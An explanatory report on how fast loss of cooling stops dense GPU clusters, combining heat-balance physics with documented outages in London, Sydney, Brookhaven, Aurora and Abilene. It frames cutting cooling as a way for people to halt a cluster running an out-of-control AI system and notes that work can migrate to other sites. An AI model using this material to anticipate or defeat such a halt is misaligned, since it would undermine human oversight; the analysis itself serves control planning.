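# How Fast Does Loss of Cooling Stop a Dense GPU Cluster?

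## How heat leaves a data center and what happens when cooling stops

A GPU cluster is a group of servers networked to work on one job together. The servers are built around graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most large AI models. They turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, and the building has to carry that heat outdoors about as fast as the servers produce it. If it can't, the servers get hotter until they slow down or shut themselves off, or until someone turns them off.

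Because a cluster depends on cooling, removing the cooling might be a way to halt it quickly. An operator, or an authority with the legal power to order it, might need to do so if, for instance, an AI system running on the cluster were out of control. A dense cluster at full load cannot run for long with no cooling at all, but published figures for how long different equipment lasts range from less than a minute to most of an hour. Much of that spread comes from differences in which part of the cooling has stopped and how much air, metal and water is available to absorb the heat.

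### From the chip to the outdoor air

In an air-cooled hall, fans inside each server pull cool air in at the front of the rack (the cabinet that holds the servers), push it across metal fins on the chips and blow it out at the back. *Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design*, a US government guide (Van Geet and Sickinger, 2024), gives the rise in air temperature as 10°F to more than 40°F, or about 6 to more than 22 kelvin (K; one kelvin equals one degree Celsius of temperature change). Operators usually arrange the racks so that their fronts face a cold aisle and their backs face a hot one, and many enclose one of the aisles to keep hot and cold air apart. The hot air then passes through an air handler, a large fan with a coil of chilled-water pipes, and returns to the racks, often through the space under a raised floor.

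The chilled water is part of the facility water loop, which carries heat from the building to the outdoor plant. At many large sites, the water runs first to a chiller, a refrigeration machine that moves its heat into a second, warmer water circuit. A cooling tower then cools this second circuit by evaporating some of its water into a stream of outdoor air. This release of heat outdoors is called heat rejection. The tower constantly loses water to evaporation and drainage, so it needs make-up water to replace it. A dry cooler, which works more like a car radiator, needs no make-up water but cannot cool the water below the outdoor air temperature. Smaller rooms often have no water circuit, only air conditioners that pass the heat to a refrigerant.

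Liquid cooling changes the indoor half of this path. A cold plate, a metal block with liquid channels, sits on each chip and absorbs its heat. A coolant distribution unit (CDU) pumps liquid through the cold plates in a closed loop and transfers the heat to the facility water loop through a heat exchanger. From there the route outdoors is much the same, although some liquid-cooled systems accept water warm enough for dry coolers to supply without a chiller. In several designs the liquid removes most but not all of the heat, so the hall still needs air handlers for the rest. Data centers use liquid cooling mainly because racks have become denser. Van Geet and Sickinger give 60 kW for a high-performance computing rack in 2013 and more than 125 kW for recent ones.

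A power cut can stop the cooling while the servers keep producing heat at the full rate. Data centers have an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), usually a bank of batteries, to run equipment until the generators start. Lin, Zhang and VanGilder, in *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage*, a 2013 white paper from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, point out that the UPS typically feeds the servers but not the fans, pumps and chillers, and that some of the cooling plant may not even have generator backup. The motors of chillers and cooling towers typically connect straight to the grid, according to *EMT Modeling and Coordinated Mode-Transition Ride-Through Control of Modern Data Centers* (2026), and their protection disconnects them when the voltage sags. Cooling also takes time to resume after power returns, because a chiller must first check its oil, compressor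 and controls. In 2013, a standard chiller took 10 to 15 minutes to deliver cold water again, and newer designs took 4 or 5.

### What fails, and how the machines stop

"Loss of cooling" covers events that unfold at very different speeds. If a fan or pump stops, the air or coolant stops moving and the heat stays close to the chips. If heat rejection fails while circulation continues, the pumps keep spreading heat through all the water in the circuit, which has to warm up before the servers lose their cooling entirely. If only the make-up water runs out, a cooling tower can keep rejecting heat until it has used the water in its basin and any reserve tank.

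*Transient Thermal Performance of Rear Door Heat Exchanger in Local Contained Environment*, by Nemati, Alissa and colleagues, compares a stopped pump with a lost chiller on a single rack with a water-cooled door at the back, running at full load, about 16 kW. When the pump stopped, the air leaving the door warmed by 0.048°C a second, or nearly 3°C a minute. When the chilled water was cut off but the pump kept running, the air warmed by only 0.021 to 0.028°C a second. With the pump off, only the water trapped in the door, about half of the water in the loop, could absorb heat. The room's own cooling kept working throughout, so these rates do not apply to a whole hall. A stopped pump should still cause faster warming there than a lost chiller, and the difference grows with the amount of water in circulation. Cadence, which sells airflow simulation software, says a large enough chilled-water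 loop delays overheating by many minutes or even hours.

Machines can slow down or switch off as they heat up. In throttling, a chip lowers its own clock speed and power to stay below a temperature limit, and the job continues more slowly. In a thermal shutdown, the hardware passes a higher limit and switches itself off. In a precautionary shutdown, staff or software switch machines off earlier, before heat damages them. Lin and colleagues write that for some sites it may be more practical to extend the running time as far as the existing design allows and plan to power down in a long outage. Operators can also switch off or slow only some machines so that the rest can keep running, which engineers call load shedding.

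These distinctions matter to anyone who wants a cluster to stop. A throttled cluster is still running. Thermal shutdown stops the work, but machines reach their limits at different times. In a precautionary shutdown, heat is the reason for switching the machines off, but it doesn't stop them directly.

### The energy balance

One equation governs the speed of all this:

rate of temperature rise = (heat produced − heat removed) / heat capacity

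The equipment's heat output is very nearly equal to the electrical power it draws. This output changes during a cooling failure. Throttling reduces it, while server fans add to it by speeding up as the air gets warmer. In an example from Van Geet and Sickinger, the fans turn 30% faster when intake air rises from 77°F to 91°F (25°C to 33°C). Fan power grows with the cube of speed, so it more than doubles.

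In a partial failure, the parts of the cooling system that still work can remove heat as fast as the hall produces it. The temperature then stops rising, and the hall may never get hot enough to stop any equipment. Mission Critical's *Maintaining Cooling in a Hot Crisis* describes a computer model of a room that loses two of its air conditioners while two others keep running. Temperatures at the four monitoring points shifted at first, one of them sharply, and then settled at new values within two minutes.

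Heat capacity is the energy needed to warm all the heated material by one kelvin. Each material's heat capacity is its mass times its specific heat, which is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of it by one kelvin.

An air-cooled hall with 1 MW of equipment, a floor of 1,000 square meters and a ceiling 4 meters high holds about 4,800 kg of air. Warming a kilogram of air by 1 kelvin takes roughly 1,000 joules, so the air in the hall has a heat capacity of about 4.8 megajoules per kelvin (MJ/K). If all cooling stops, the equipment adds one megajoule of heat every second, and the air warms by about 0.2 K a second, or 12 K a minute.

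The racks and servers also absorb heat, which slows the temperature rise. Lin and colleagues assume an average rack mass of 545 kg. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), which applies the same equation to computers in space, uses 500 joules per kilogram per kelvin for the specific heat of electronics. On those figures, 147 racks drawing just under 7 kW each add about 40 MJ/K of heat capacity, which brings the total to about 45 MJ/K and slows the rise to 1.3 K a minute. With intake air at 22°C when cooling stops, the hall would reach 32°C in about 50 seconds if only the air warmed, and in seven and a half minutes if the racks and servers warmed with it.

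Real halls mostly fall between the two because the metal takes time to start absorbing heat. In the first moments nearly all the heat goes into the air, and Lin and colleagues expect an initial rise that "could easily be 5°C/minute" or more. Then the solid parts begin to absorb a share, including those inside running servers, which are already hot. As the intake air warms, the chips can pass less heat to it, and the chassis and circuit boards take up the rest. The air temperature therefore rises steeply at first and then more slowly. In the white paper's simulation of a small room where no cooling returns, the average air temperature rose from 28.4°C to 32.5°C in 30 seconds and to 34.7°C after one minute. Four minutes later it was only 37.3°C.

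Temperatures within the room can also differ from the average. In the same simulation, the cold aisles soon became hotter than the hot aisles because the racks were drawing in their own exhaust. Walls, floor slabs and the water in cooling coils can absorb heat too, so a room with a lot of them may warm more slowly than 1.3 K a minute.

Higher density, however, leaves less time. If the same racks draw twice the power, the temperature rises twice as fast. A 125 kW rack draws about eighteen times as much power as a rack in the example above, but has less than eighteen times the mass to absorb the heat. There is even less time when only a cold plate and a little coolant absorb a chip's heat. *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers* (Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia) reports that in laboratory tests of direct liquid cooling, a failure could lead to shutdown in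 less than a minute.

### What engineers expected before 2022

Before the London cooling failures of July 2022, most published work on cooling outages asked how soon the air entering the servers would leave an accepted range. The usual ranges come from ASHRAE, the American Society of Heating, Refrigerating and Air-Conditioning Engineers, which draws them up with equipment manufacturers. Van Geet and Sickinger reproduce the 2021 edition, which sorts air-cooled equipment into classes by the temperatures it tolerates:

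| Equipment class | Recommended intake air | Allowable intake air |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 18–27°C | 15–32°C |
| A2 | 18–27°C | 10–35°C |
| A3 | 18–27°C | 5–40°C |
| A4 | 18–27°C | 5–45°C |

The recommended temperature range is based on reliability, and the allowable range on whether the equipment functions, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Thermal Guidelines and Temperature Measurements in Data Centers* (2021). Both apply to the air at the rack's intake, not to the chip or the room as a whole. Most data center hardware belongs to class A1 or A2, according to TechTarget's *Data center temperature and humidity guidelines*, so the upper limits that usually matter are 32°C for A1 and 35°C for A2.

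Passing those limits does not switch a server off. One machine in the test hall of *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) had a safety threshold of 45°C at its intake. Milder overheating mostly causes wear. The same paper gives ASHRAE's estimate that equipment fails 1.61 times as often at 37.5°C as at 20°C. The time a study reports for reaching 32°C is therefore when an operator has reason to start worrying, but only a rough lower bound on when an air-cooled cluster would stop by itself.

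Lin and colleagues again give the fullest worked case, a model of a 400 kW hall, 30 by 24 meters, with 4 kW racks and supply air at 20°C. They assume that the air mixes perfectly and the walls absorb no heat. When utility power fails, the UPS powers only the servers, so the room heats quickly for one minute, until a generator restarts the fans and pumps. The room then cools because the water in the pipes is still cold, and heats again as that water warms. The chiller restarts at 12 minutes. Room air peaks at 41°C (106°F), close to but not clearly above a temperature at which servers might shut down, and returns to the allowable limit about 17 minutes after the power cut. If the chiller restarted in 4 minutes, the air would exceed the limit only slightly.

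The result depends heavily on power density. Lin and colleagues also tried a better-protected version of the hall, with a quick-start chiller, backup power for fans and pumps, and a small tank of chilled water. It stayed within the limit at 4 kW a rack but exceeded it at 8 and 12 kW. *The Heat Is On But The CRACs Are Off Now What*, a 2013 trade article in ACHR News, modeled 30 seconds without airflow in two rooms. The intake air stayed well within the allowable range at 50 watts per square foot but passed 100°F (38°C) at 150 watts per square foot. The 1 MW hall above falls between the two rooms, at about 93 watts per square foot.

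The article opens with a case close to deliberate removal of cooling. After Hurricane Sandy cut power to Lower Manhattan in October 2012, the data center operator Zayo ran on generators for three days until they began having problems. Zayo had to shed load to avoid losing the whole site, and it chose to turn off part of the cooling. Thermal runaway, a rise in temperature that the remaining cooling could not contain, soon followed.

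Measurements could make the time available after a cooling failure look much longer than the models did. In a 2018 experiment at Binghamton University, Tradat, Puvvadi and colleagues ran 242 servers at full load, 88 kW in all, in a 215-square-meter laboratory with supply air at 15°C. They then stopped the cooling unit's fan and measured the ride-through time, here the time until the intake air reached 32°C. For each of three server models, they tracked the machine with the hottest intake reading. Sensors mounted outside the servers reached 32°C after 44 minutes for one model and never reached it during the 46-minute failure for the other two. The servers' own intake sensors reached 32°C after 11, 24 and 30 minutes.

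The 11-minute reading came from a server model in which hot air leaked back inside the case and raised the sensor's reading. The outside sensors were also an incomplete guide, because the processors in that model reached 95°C while the air in front of them was still below 32°C. The times were long partly because the air started out cold and the servers' fans kept drawing air from under the floor and through the stopped cooling unit, where the cold coil still removed some heat. When the researchers repeated the test and opened the doors of the enclosed aisle after five minutes, the servers drew in warm room air instead, and the time fell from 44 minutes to 26.

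Practitioners disagreed about how quickly a data center overheats, which is unsurprising given how much these results vary. Upsite Technologies' *Understanding the Relationship between Uptime and IT Intake Temperatures* reports claims ranging from shutdown temperatures within 5 or 6 seconds to a denial that thermal runaway exists. It also reports that ceiling height, the amount of exposed metal, aisle enclosure and density affect the outcome more than colder supply air does. IBM told customers that intake air could leave the allowable range in minutes or even seconds, depending on the type of failure. The common rule of thumb remained minutes. In October 2023, Uptime Institute slides at the *COOLERCHIPS Kickoff meeting* (2023), held by the US energy research agency ARPA-E, still described cooling failures as tolerable for "minutes rather than seconds".

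That rule came from air-cooled rooms, where the air and the metal absorb heat and slow the temperature rise when cooling stops. There was much less evidence for liquid-cooled equipment, and ASHRAE has sought research on how quickly cooling failures develop in such equipment, including partial and full loss of coolant flow at up to 1,000 watts per chip.

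## The London cooling failures of July 2022

On the afternoon of Tuesday 19 July 2022, London data centers used by Google, Oracle and a large hospital trust overheated. The Met Office's *What are the top ten highest temperatures recorded in July?* lists 40.3°C at Coningsby in Lincolnshire that day, a national record, and Heathrow Airport in west London also passed 40°C. According to the Met Office's *July heat review*, the agency issued an amber warning six days ahead, its longest notice ever, and then its first red warning for extreme heat.

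Models and laboratory tests had shown how fast an empty or idealized hall heats up. The London failures also show how staff respond as a working hall heats up, and what condition the equipment is in afterwards. The table gives the main times in British Summer Time (BST), and "next day" means 20 July.

| | Google | Oracle | Guy's Hospital | St Thomas' Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sign of trouble | 14:33 | 14:10 | 11:29 | 12:05 |
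| Equipment goes off or fails | 18:05, by decision | time unclear | from 13:34, by decision | 14:22, disk failures |
| Cooling or hall temperature back to normal | 22:13 | by 04:57 next day | 17:20 | 17:20 |
| Most services back | 12:28 next day | by 04:57 next day | about six weeks later | about six weeks later |

### Google

Google divides its London cloud region into three zones so that a fault in one should leave the other two running. The building that overheated held part of one zone. According to Google Cloud's incident report, *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022), engineers received an alert about two of the building's cooling systems at 14:33 and were considering what to do by 15:02.

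Google first shed load by ending 42% of the preemptible virtual machines across the whole region at 16:06. A virtual machine is a share of a server that a customer rents as if it were a separate computer, and a preemptible one costs less because Google may end it at any time. Ending virtual machines leaves the servers on, but with less work to do they draw less power and give off less heat. Google also wanted to free space in the two healthy zones for work that would have to move there.

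It wasn't enough, so at 18:05, about three and a half hours after the alert, the engineers decided to power down the building's servers as a precaution against damage and an even longer outage. This stopped about 35% of the zone's virtual machines. Google's account gives no hall temperatures, so an outsider can't tell how close the servers were to switching themselves off.

The building had probably been short of cooling since well before the alert. In a preliminary report two days later, Google said cooling had been impaired from 12:30 and blamed two separate chiller failures combined with the hot weather. It also said servers went off at 17:04, an hour earlier than in the final report. The final report's entries for individual services suggest that the shutdown came in stages. In those entries, 38% of the zone's disk volumes became unavailable at 17:13, some databases at 17:25, and the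 virtual machines stopped at 18:07. The building therefore ran with impaired cooling for roughly four and a half to five and a half hours, depending on which report's shutdown time is right.

Google later committed to finding ways to "progressively decrease the thermal load within a single data center space", to make a full shutdown less likely. The 42% cut in July 2022 had applied to the whole region, and much of it presumably fell on buildings that were not hot. A cut confined to the overheating hall would remove more heat there and interrupt fewer customers. It would also let an operator decide in software how much of the hall keeps running, with finer control than someone could get by using heat to halt a cluster.

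A mistake in Google's response caused some customers to lose service before the building was powered down. At the start of the incident, Google routed internal traffic away from all three zones, although only one was affected, and did not correct this until 20:35. As a result, storage services could not reach some of their copies of customers' files, and file reads began to fail at 15:18, nearly three hours before the power-down.

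Repairs to the cooling took until 22:13, a little over four hours after the power-down. Google's engineers then had to start services in a careful order, and most virtual machines did not start coming back until 04:18 the next morning. Google Cloud counted its services as restored at 12:28, more than 14 hours after the repair. About 0.6% of the zone's virtual machines needed manual work, which lasted until 10:32 on 21 July.

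### Oracle

Oracle published far less, mostly in short status notices that the press copied. BornCity's *Heat wave brings Google and Oracle cloud to its knees in UK* (2022) reproduces one that gives the start as 13:10 UTC, or 14:10 in London. IT Brew and Computer Weekly's *UK heatwave sparks cooling system meltdown* give about 13:00, probably because they took UTC for local time. Oracle reported the overheating just before 16:00, according to the BBC's *Heatwave forced Google and Oracle to shut down computers*. Oracle said two cooler units had failed when "they were required to operate above their design limits".

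How the machines shut down is less clear. The BBC quotes Oracle telling customers that rising temperatures "caused some systems to shut down as a protective measure", which sounds like thermal shutdown. DCD's *Cooling failure brings down Google Cloud data center in London* quotes another notice that part of the infrastructure needed "to be powered down to prevent uncontrolled hardware failures". Computer Weekly quotes Oracle describing this as a step to limit any long-term impact on customers, so at least some of the shutdown looks deliberate. Some machines could have shut down automatically while staff powered down others.

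It is also unclear from the notices how long the hall kept running after its cooling failed. They give no time for the shutdown, and 14:10 could be when the coolers failed or when customers first lost service. The case is therefore weak evidence of how fast a loss of cooling stops a hall, though it confirms that cooling plant can fail when the weather pushes it past its design limits.

SiliconANGLE's *Google and Oracle suffer outages in UK from record-breaking heatwave* (2022) reports that Oracle announced at 22:28 that services were back, while repair work to lower temperatures further continued. By 04:57 the hall was at its normal temperature and engineers had manually restarted the virtual machines that had not recovered on their own. One group of services still had problems, and Oracle declared the incident resolved shortly after 10:00.

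### Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals

The most detailed account is the hospital trust's review of the incident (Guy's and St Thomas', 2023), which describes what happened at its two data centers almost minute by minute. The data centers were less than two miles apart and housed 371 IT systems, including patient records and electronic prescribing. Each was meant to take over if the other failed.

The hall at Guy's had four air conditioners, which released their heat through condensers (outdoor coils with fans) on a nearby roof. The maintenance contractor said they were designed for outdoor temperatures up to 32°C but could run above that for short periods, and they had withstood 38°C in July 2019. The first alert came at 11:29, when the hall reached 26°C, up from its usual temperature of about 20°C. At 12:18 one unit shut down when high pressure in its condenser tripped a safety switch. Seventeen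 more trips followed within 40 minutes. Staff began a controlled shutdown of some equipment at 13:34 to reduce the heat. The hall had reached 45°C by 14:10, when an engineer started spraying the condensers with water. It peaked at 50.3°C six minutes later.

Despite the controlled shutdown, some network components overheated and stopped working. The hall had cooled by 17:20 and was operational again by 09:15 the next morning.

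At St Thomas' the cooling weakened but did not fail completely. A sensor near the outdoor condensers detected rising temperatures at 12:05. The hall was at 25°C by 13:15 and 36.2°C by 14:16, still below the equipment's 40°C limit. At 14:22 the IT contractor received reports of numerous disk failures in a storage area network, a bank of disks shared by many servers. Reports of further failures continued until 22:00, more than four hours after the hall had returned to normal temperature.

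The cooler of the two halls therefore suffered the worse damage. Guy's and St Thomas' names three probable factors, namely the age of the equipment, low humidity and high temperature, and considers a combination likely but could not determine how much each contributed. The storage dated from 2015/16 and was nearing the end of its life. Relative humidity had fallen below the recommended 20%, which raises the risk of damage from static electricity. (Warming air lowers its relative humidity even if no moisture leaves the room.)

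NetApp, which made the storage equipment, suggested more specific causes. Some disks may have exceeded their recommended lifetime, though the trust could not confirm their age. The software may also have lacked a bug fix, but this was still unresolved in January 2023. NetApp also pointed to the size of the disk groups, which each held 20 to 22 disks and could survive the loss of only two, so a larger group was more likely to fail. The review accepted this reasoning but did not find that the group size, which was within the technical guidance, had been a material factor. It found no evidence of sabotage or a cyberattack.

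The recorded peak of 36.2°C may understate how hot the hall became, because the failing storage stopped the email alerts at 14:16, the same minute as that reading. Individual machines can also be much hotter than a room reading suggests. At 13:06, when the hall as a whole was still near 25°C, one equipment shelf at St Thomas' read 43°C. That shelf was not part of the storage that failed, and it kept working.

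Delays in responding made the failures worse at both sites. At St Thomas', staff had planned to hose down the condensers but had trouble connecting the hose. At Guy's, where earlier heatwaves had caused no problems, staff had no such plan and at first could not find a water supply on the roof. The review concluded that earlier cooling could have prevented the failures. It also criticized the division of responsibility for the halls among the trust's IT department and several contractors.

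Restoring the IT systems took far longer than restoring the cooling. The trust went about six weeks without full access to its core clinical systems. The storage failure had affected 750 servers, 145 of them physically damaged, and replacement storage took about four weeks to arrive. Staff had to bring the 371 systems back in a particular order, and some of them depended on each other in ways nobody had recorded. The list of the planned order was on one of the damaged disks. Backups limited any data loss to changes made in the 24 hours before the failure.

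The trust spent £1.4 million outside its budget on technology to deal with the incident. In the two weeks to 31 July, it carried out 71% of its usual planned surgical admissions and 68% of its usual diagnostic tests. By the time of the review, staff had reported 166 incidents linked to the outage. The trust classed 145 as no harm, 20 as low harm and one as moderate harm. In the moderate case, a pancreas transplant could not go ahead because staff could not have monitored the patient's blood results without delay. The patient later had a successful transplant. The trust had found no deaths or severe harm due to the outage, but it was still checking for harm.

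### Why the halls lasted for hours

Before 2022, the rule of thumb was that an air-cooled hall would overheat within minutes of losing cooling. In the July heatwave, Google's building ran for hours, and the hall at Guy's took two hours and 47 minutes to go from its first alert to its peak temperature. Most of the difference arises because the earlier estimates usually assumed that all cooling stopped at once, whereas in the heatwave it weakened in stages and kept removing some of the heat.

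The 1 MW example hall, with a heat capacity of 45 MJ/K, warms by 1.3 K a minute with no cooling. If the cooling still removes 90% of the heat, the hall warms by 0.13 K a minute and takes 75 minutes to gain 10 K. The average warming rate at Guy's between 11:29 and 14:16 was 0.15 K a minute.

The final rise was much faster than that average. Between 14:10 and 14:16 the temperature at Guy's rose by 5.3°C, or nearly 0.9°C a minute, even though staff had been shutting equipment down for half an hour. If both readings came from the same sensor, the hall was by then heating at about two-thirds of the rate of the example hall with no cooling. Operators had hours to act while the cooling was only weakened, but once most of it had failed, the old rule that they have minutes was about right.

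The type of cooling also made a difference. In *Extreme heat stress-tests European data centers*, an analysis for the Uptime Institute, Bizo (2022) considers the most vulnerable systems to be those whose compressors release heat directly into the outdoor air. Compressors have to work harder when that air is hotter, which makes them more likely to fail. Evaporative cooling held up well because water evaporated easily into the heatwave's dry air. Cooling failures can also have triggers other than outdoor heat. Google Cloud (2026) traces one in the Netherlands in July 2026 to a three-millisecond drop in voltage.

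### Shared weather and backup sites

The hospital trust had planned for the loss of either data center. When Guy's began to fail, staff prepared to move its applications to St Thomas', but then the storage there failed too. The software that copied data between the two sites was left in a conflicted state that staff had to resolve by hand. A second site less than two miles away protects against faults that strike one site at a time, such as a broken compressor or a local fire, but offers much less protection against hot weather.

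More distance between sites would have helped only somewhat, because the heat was nationwide. The Met Office calculates that the average maximum temperature across the UK exceeded 30°C for the first time, and that on 19 July it was 2°C above the previous record. A second site with a different type of cooling, or with more spare capacity, might have provided better protection.

Google Cloud reports a cooling failure in only one of the buildings that served its three London zones, so the shared weather did not make failure inevitable. Bizo thought that most data centers had probably avoided a major incident because they had spare cooling equipment and were not running at full load. He noted that cloud providers tend to run their machines harder, which leaves less margin. Many sites also have outdated design temperatures, some by more than a decade.

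When Google powered down its building, several of its services moved work to other data centers and kept running. Cutting the cooling to one building therefore does not stop software that can run in another, unless heat or some other cause disables both.

### How far the 2022 cases apply to GPU clusters

None of these halls housed a dense GPU cluster. Google's and Oracle's ran general cloud services, and the hospital halls, which dated from 2007 and 2012, ran mostly legacy systems, so the hours they lasted are a poor guide to how long a dense cluster would last. If the example hall drew five times as much power with the same heat capacity, a 10% shortfall in cooling would warm it by 10 K in 15 minutes instead of 75.

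A GPU cluster may also have fewer ways to gain time. Google could end low-priority work and avoid disrupting its other customers for another two hours. A cluster training a single model has no low-priority work to end, so its operator would probably have to slow or pause the whole job. A partial reduction in load would therefore be more disruptive, though a single job would also be easier to stop.

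The outdoor cooling equipment for GPU halls and ordinary server halls is more alike. Chillers for both must release heat into the outside air, so a heatwave can gradually weaken either. Staff who notice in time could then choose to shut down, as Google's engineers did.

The damage at St Thomas' also matters for GPU clusters, which depend on disks and network equipment that may be air-cooled even where the GPUs have cold plates. An authority that halted a cluster because of what was running on it would probably want to examine the stored data afterwards, and letting the hall overheat would put that data at risk. Guy's reached a much higher temperature than St Thomas' but was operational the next morning. Unlike at St Thomas', staff there had begun switching equipment off before the peak. The storage at St Thomas' was also old, so the comparison doesn't show how much the early shutdown helped.

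## Cooling outages from Sydney in 2023 to the Netherlands in 2026

Extreme heat set off the London failures of July 2022, but most of the larger cooling outages made public since then had other causes. Dips in grid voltage stopped the cooling in Sydney and the Netherlands, a failed UPS stopped it at an American national laboratory, and freezing weather disrupted it in Illinois and Texas. The laboratory's computing center and the OpenAI campus in Texas resemble a dense GPU cluster more than the London halls did. But neither outage has a published timeline, so the best-documented timings still come from ordinary cloud halls.

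### Sydney, August 2023

On the evening of 30 August 2023, lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles from a group of Microsoft data centers in Sydney. The grid voltage dipped at 08:41 UTC, and chillers at several of the data centers shut down. According to Microsoft's final review, quoted in the trade publication DatacenterDynamics, some chillers restarted on their own, but 13 had to be restarted by hand. Staff went up to the roofs and worked through the data centers one at a time. By the time they reached the last five chillers, the water was so warm that a protective lock kept the machines from starting, because running with overly warm water could damage them.

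Those five chillers cooled two adjacent halls, which needed at least four chillers. The halls had seven, with five in use and two on standby. iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*, which covers Microsoft's preliminary review, reports that all five running chillers faulted and only one standby unit worked. That left the halls with about a quarter of the minimum cooling they were meant to have.

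According to the timeline in Brent Ozar Unlimited's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023), the five chillers failed at 08:43. Monitoring first detected storage and database failures at 10:30, an hour and 47 minutes later. By 11:15, staff had restarted the chillers several times but could not get them to run steadily. At 11:34, 2 hours and 51 minutes after the chillers failed, staff began shutting down equipment in both halls. Google's London building had run slightly longer after its first alert. Microsoft published no hall temperatures, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay came from the one working chiller and how much from cold water already in the pipes.

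Accounts differ on what triggered the shutdown. Brent Ozar Unlimited's timeline describes it as a decision. According to the final review, staff started a remote shutdown after rising temperatures had already caused some equipment to switch itself off. Information Age's *Microsoft outage worsened by staff shortage* quotes Microsoft as saying that thermal warnings "directed a shutdown" of selected equipment "by design". Most likely, some machines switched themselves off because of the heat, and staff then followed a procedure that required them to switch off others once thermal warnings appeared.

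As the servers gave off less heat, the water cooled enough for the chillers to restart, and they were running by 12:12, 38 minutes after the shutdown began. The halls were back at normal temperatures by 13:30, and all the equipment had power by 15:10. Restarting the chillers sooner would have avoided the shutdown, but once the water was too warm, shedding load was the only way to get them running again. Ron Davis of the Uptime Institute told DatacenterDynamics that he had been involved in a similar incident, in which backup equipment failed to start and the water quickly became too warm for any chiller to restart.

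Most services had recovered by 22:40, about 14 hours after the chillers failed, but the last did not recover until 3 September. Heat had damaged some of the storage hardware. Staff had to take components out and put them back one at a time to find the faulty ones. They then temporarily reinstalled some faulty parts to recover all the data. So much storage was off or damaged that some customers could not reach any copy of their data. A group of servers holding more than 250,000 databases also failed, and Microsoft had no well-tested tools for moving databases out of a failed group.

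Microsoft first blamed a shortage of staff, because only three people on the night shift were available to restart chillers across a very large site. It raised the night shift to seven. In its final review, it concluded that three would have been enough if they had started with the chillers that carried the most load. It has since adopted that order and updated the software that should have restarted the chillers automatically.

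Oracle's NetSuite business software also lost its Sydney data center that day. NetSuite blamed "an interruption in the chiller plant as a result of a lightning storm", according to W.Media's *Oracle Netsuite and Azure Sydney downtime*. Sites on the same grid can evidently lose cooling together, much as the London sites did when they faced the same heat.

### Brookhaven and West Europe, 2025

The large scientific computing center at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State lost all its cooling on 29 August 2025. The main public record is the laboratory's slides from a meeting four days later, *Major Data Center Outage 8/29* (2025). At about 1:45 p.m. on the 29th, a UPS failed and cut off 1.2 MW of power. Up to 40 racks of computing equipment and up to 40 racks of storage and other infrastructure lost power at once. Staff noticed the problem when the diesel generators started.

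The UPS failure also shut down every chiller and water pump. The center had three sets of chillers and pumps, each on a different UPS, so one UPS failure should not have stopped them all. The laboratory had not found the reason by the time of the meeting. The hall overheated, and staff began switching off computing equipment to reduce the load. Engineers traced the UPS failure to a blown inverter and connected the affected racks directly to the grid. They then restarted the chillers and pumps, and then the computers.

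The slides don't include temperatures, the times when staff shut machines down, or the recovery time. Even with those figures, the case would be hard to use to measure ride-through time, because so many racks had already lost power before the hall warmed. It does show that a high-performance computing site can lose several supposedly separate cooling systems at once. Staff there responded by switching machines off, as Google's staff had in London.

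Microsoft had another cooling failure on 5 November 2025, in its West Europe region. According to its status message, reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in Microsoft Azure* (2025), customers felt the effects from about 17:00 UTC. A "thermal event affecting datacenter cooling systems" had taken some storage units offline in one of the region's zones, and Microsoft warned that services in the other zones might fail too if they depended on those units. A cooling failure could therefore interrupt work in buildings that were not hot, which limits how precisely overheating can stop a particular set of machines.

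Recovery took at least nine hours. Metallic's *Platform Degradition* (2025), a status page for a backup service that runs on Microsoft's cloud, lists storage units as still recovering at 02:03 UTC the next morning. Microsoft's *Azure Incident Retrospective*, which announces two webcasts about the outage, dates it to 5–6 November. None of these pages makes clear when the cooling failed or whether the storage switched itself off.

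### Aurora, November 2025

Later that month, a cooling failure at a data center in Aurora, Illinois, stopped trading on some of the world's largest financial markets for more than 10 hours. CME Group, a derivatives exchange, runs its markets from the site, which belongs to the operator CyrusOne. CyrusOne told Bloomberg that staff and contractors had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather (*CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, 2025). The cooling system became overloaded and temperatures rose, although the site never lost power. CME added that the first repair attempts made the problem worse and eventually caused several chillers to fail.

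Cold air outdoors ought to make it easier to get rid of heat, but that only helps if the towers and chillers still work.

The trouble built up slowly. Bloomberg later saw a confidential report on the causes. Its article *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025) puts CyrusOne's first notice to customers at 4:19 a.m. Central time on 27 November, about 12 hours before the outage took the markets down. The cooling was probably still removing most of the heat for much of that period, so the 12 hours were not ride-through time. The published accounts leave out when the cooling stopped removing most of the heat, how hot the halls became, and whether the trading machines shut themselves down or someone switched them off.

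CME had a backup site in the New York area but decided against moving there because it expected a short outage, based on the information it had. Google's engineers in London and Microsoft's in Sydney faced a similar choice. In each case someone had to guess how long a repair would take, which helped determine how long the machines kept running.

### Abilene, early 2026

The closest case to a dense GPU cluster is OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an entry in Epoch AI's directory of AI data centers, estimates that by November 2026 the site had 824 MW of power for computing and used Nvidia's B200 and B300 GPUs. The campus was much smaller when the outage happened. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* describes two buildings, with six more due to open during 2026.

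TechRadar reports that extreme winter weather affected the site's liquid-cooling equipment and caused an outage of several days. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled as firm can't reach terms* also reports that the weather disrupted parts of the liquid cooling. Both articles are mainly about a failed plan to expand the campus, and both draw on Bloomberg's reporting, so neither independently confirms the other. Oracle, which owns the chips, called the coverage "false and incorrect", according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. Oracle seems to have been disputing reports that the project had been canceled, and the same article still reports the weather damage as fact.

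The outage confirms that losing part of the liquid cooling can take a GPU site offline for days, but it doesn't show how quickly the GPUs stopped. No public record shows which equipment failed, how many racks lost cooling, or whether the chips throttled, shut down automatically or were deliberately switched off. Slow repairs could account for the days offline even if the racks stopped within minutes.

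### Northern Virginia, May 2026

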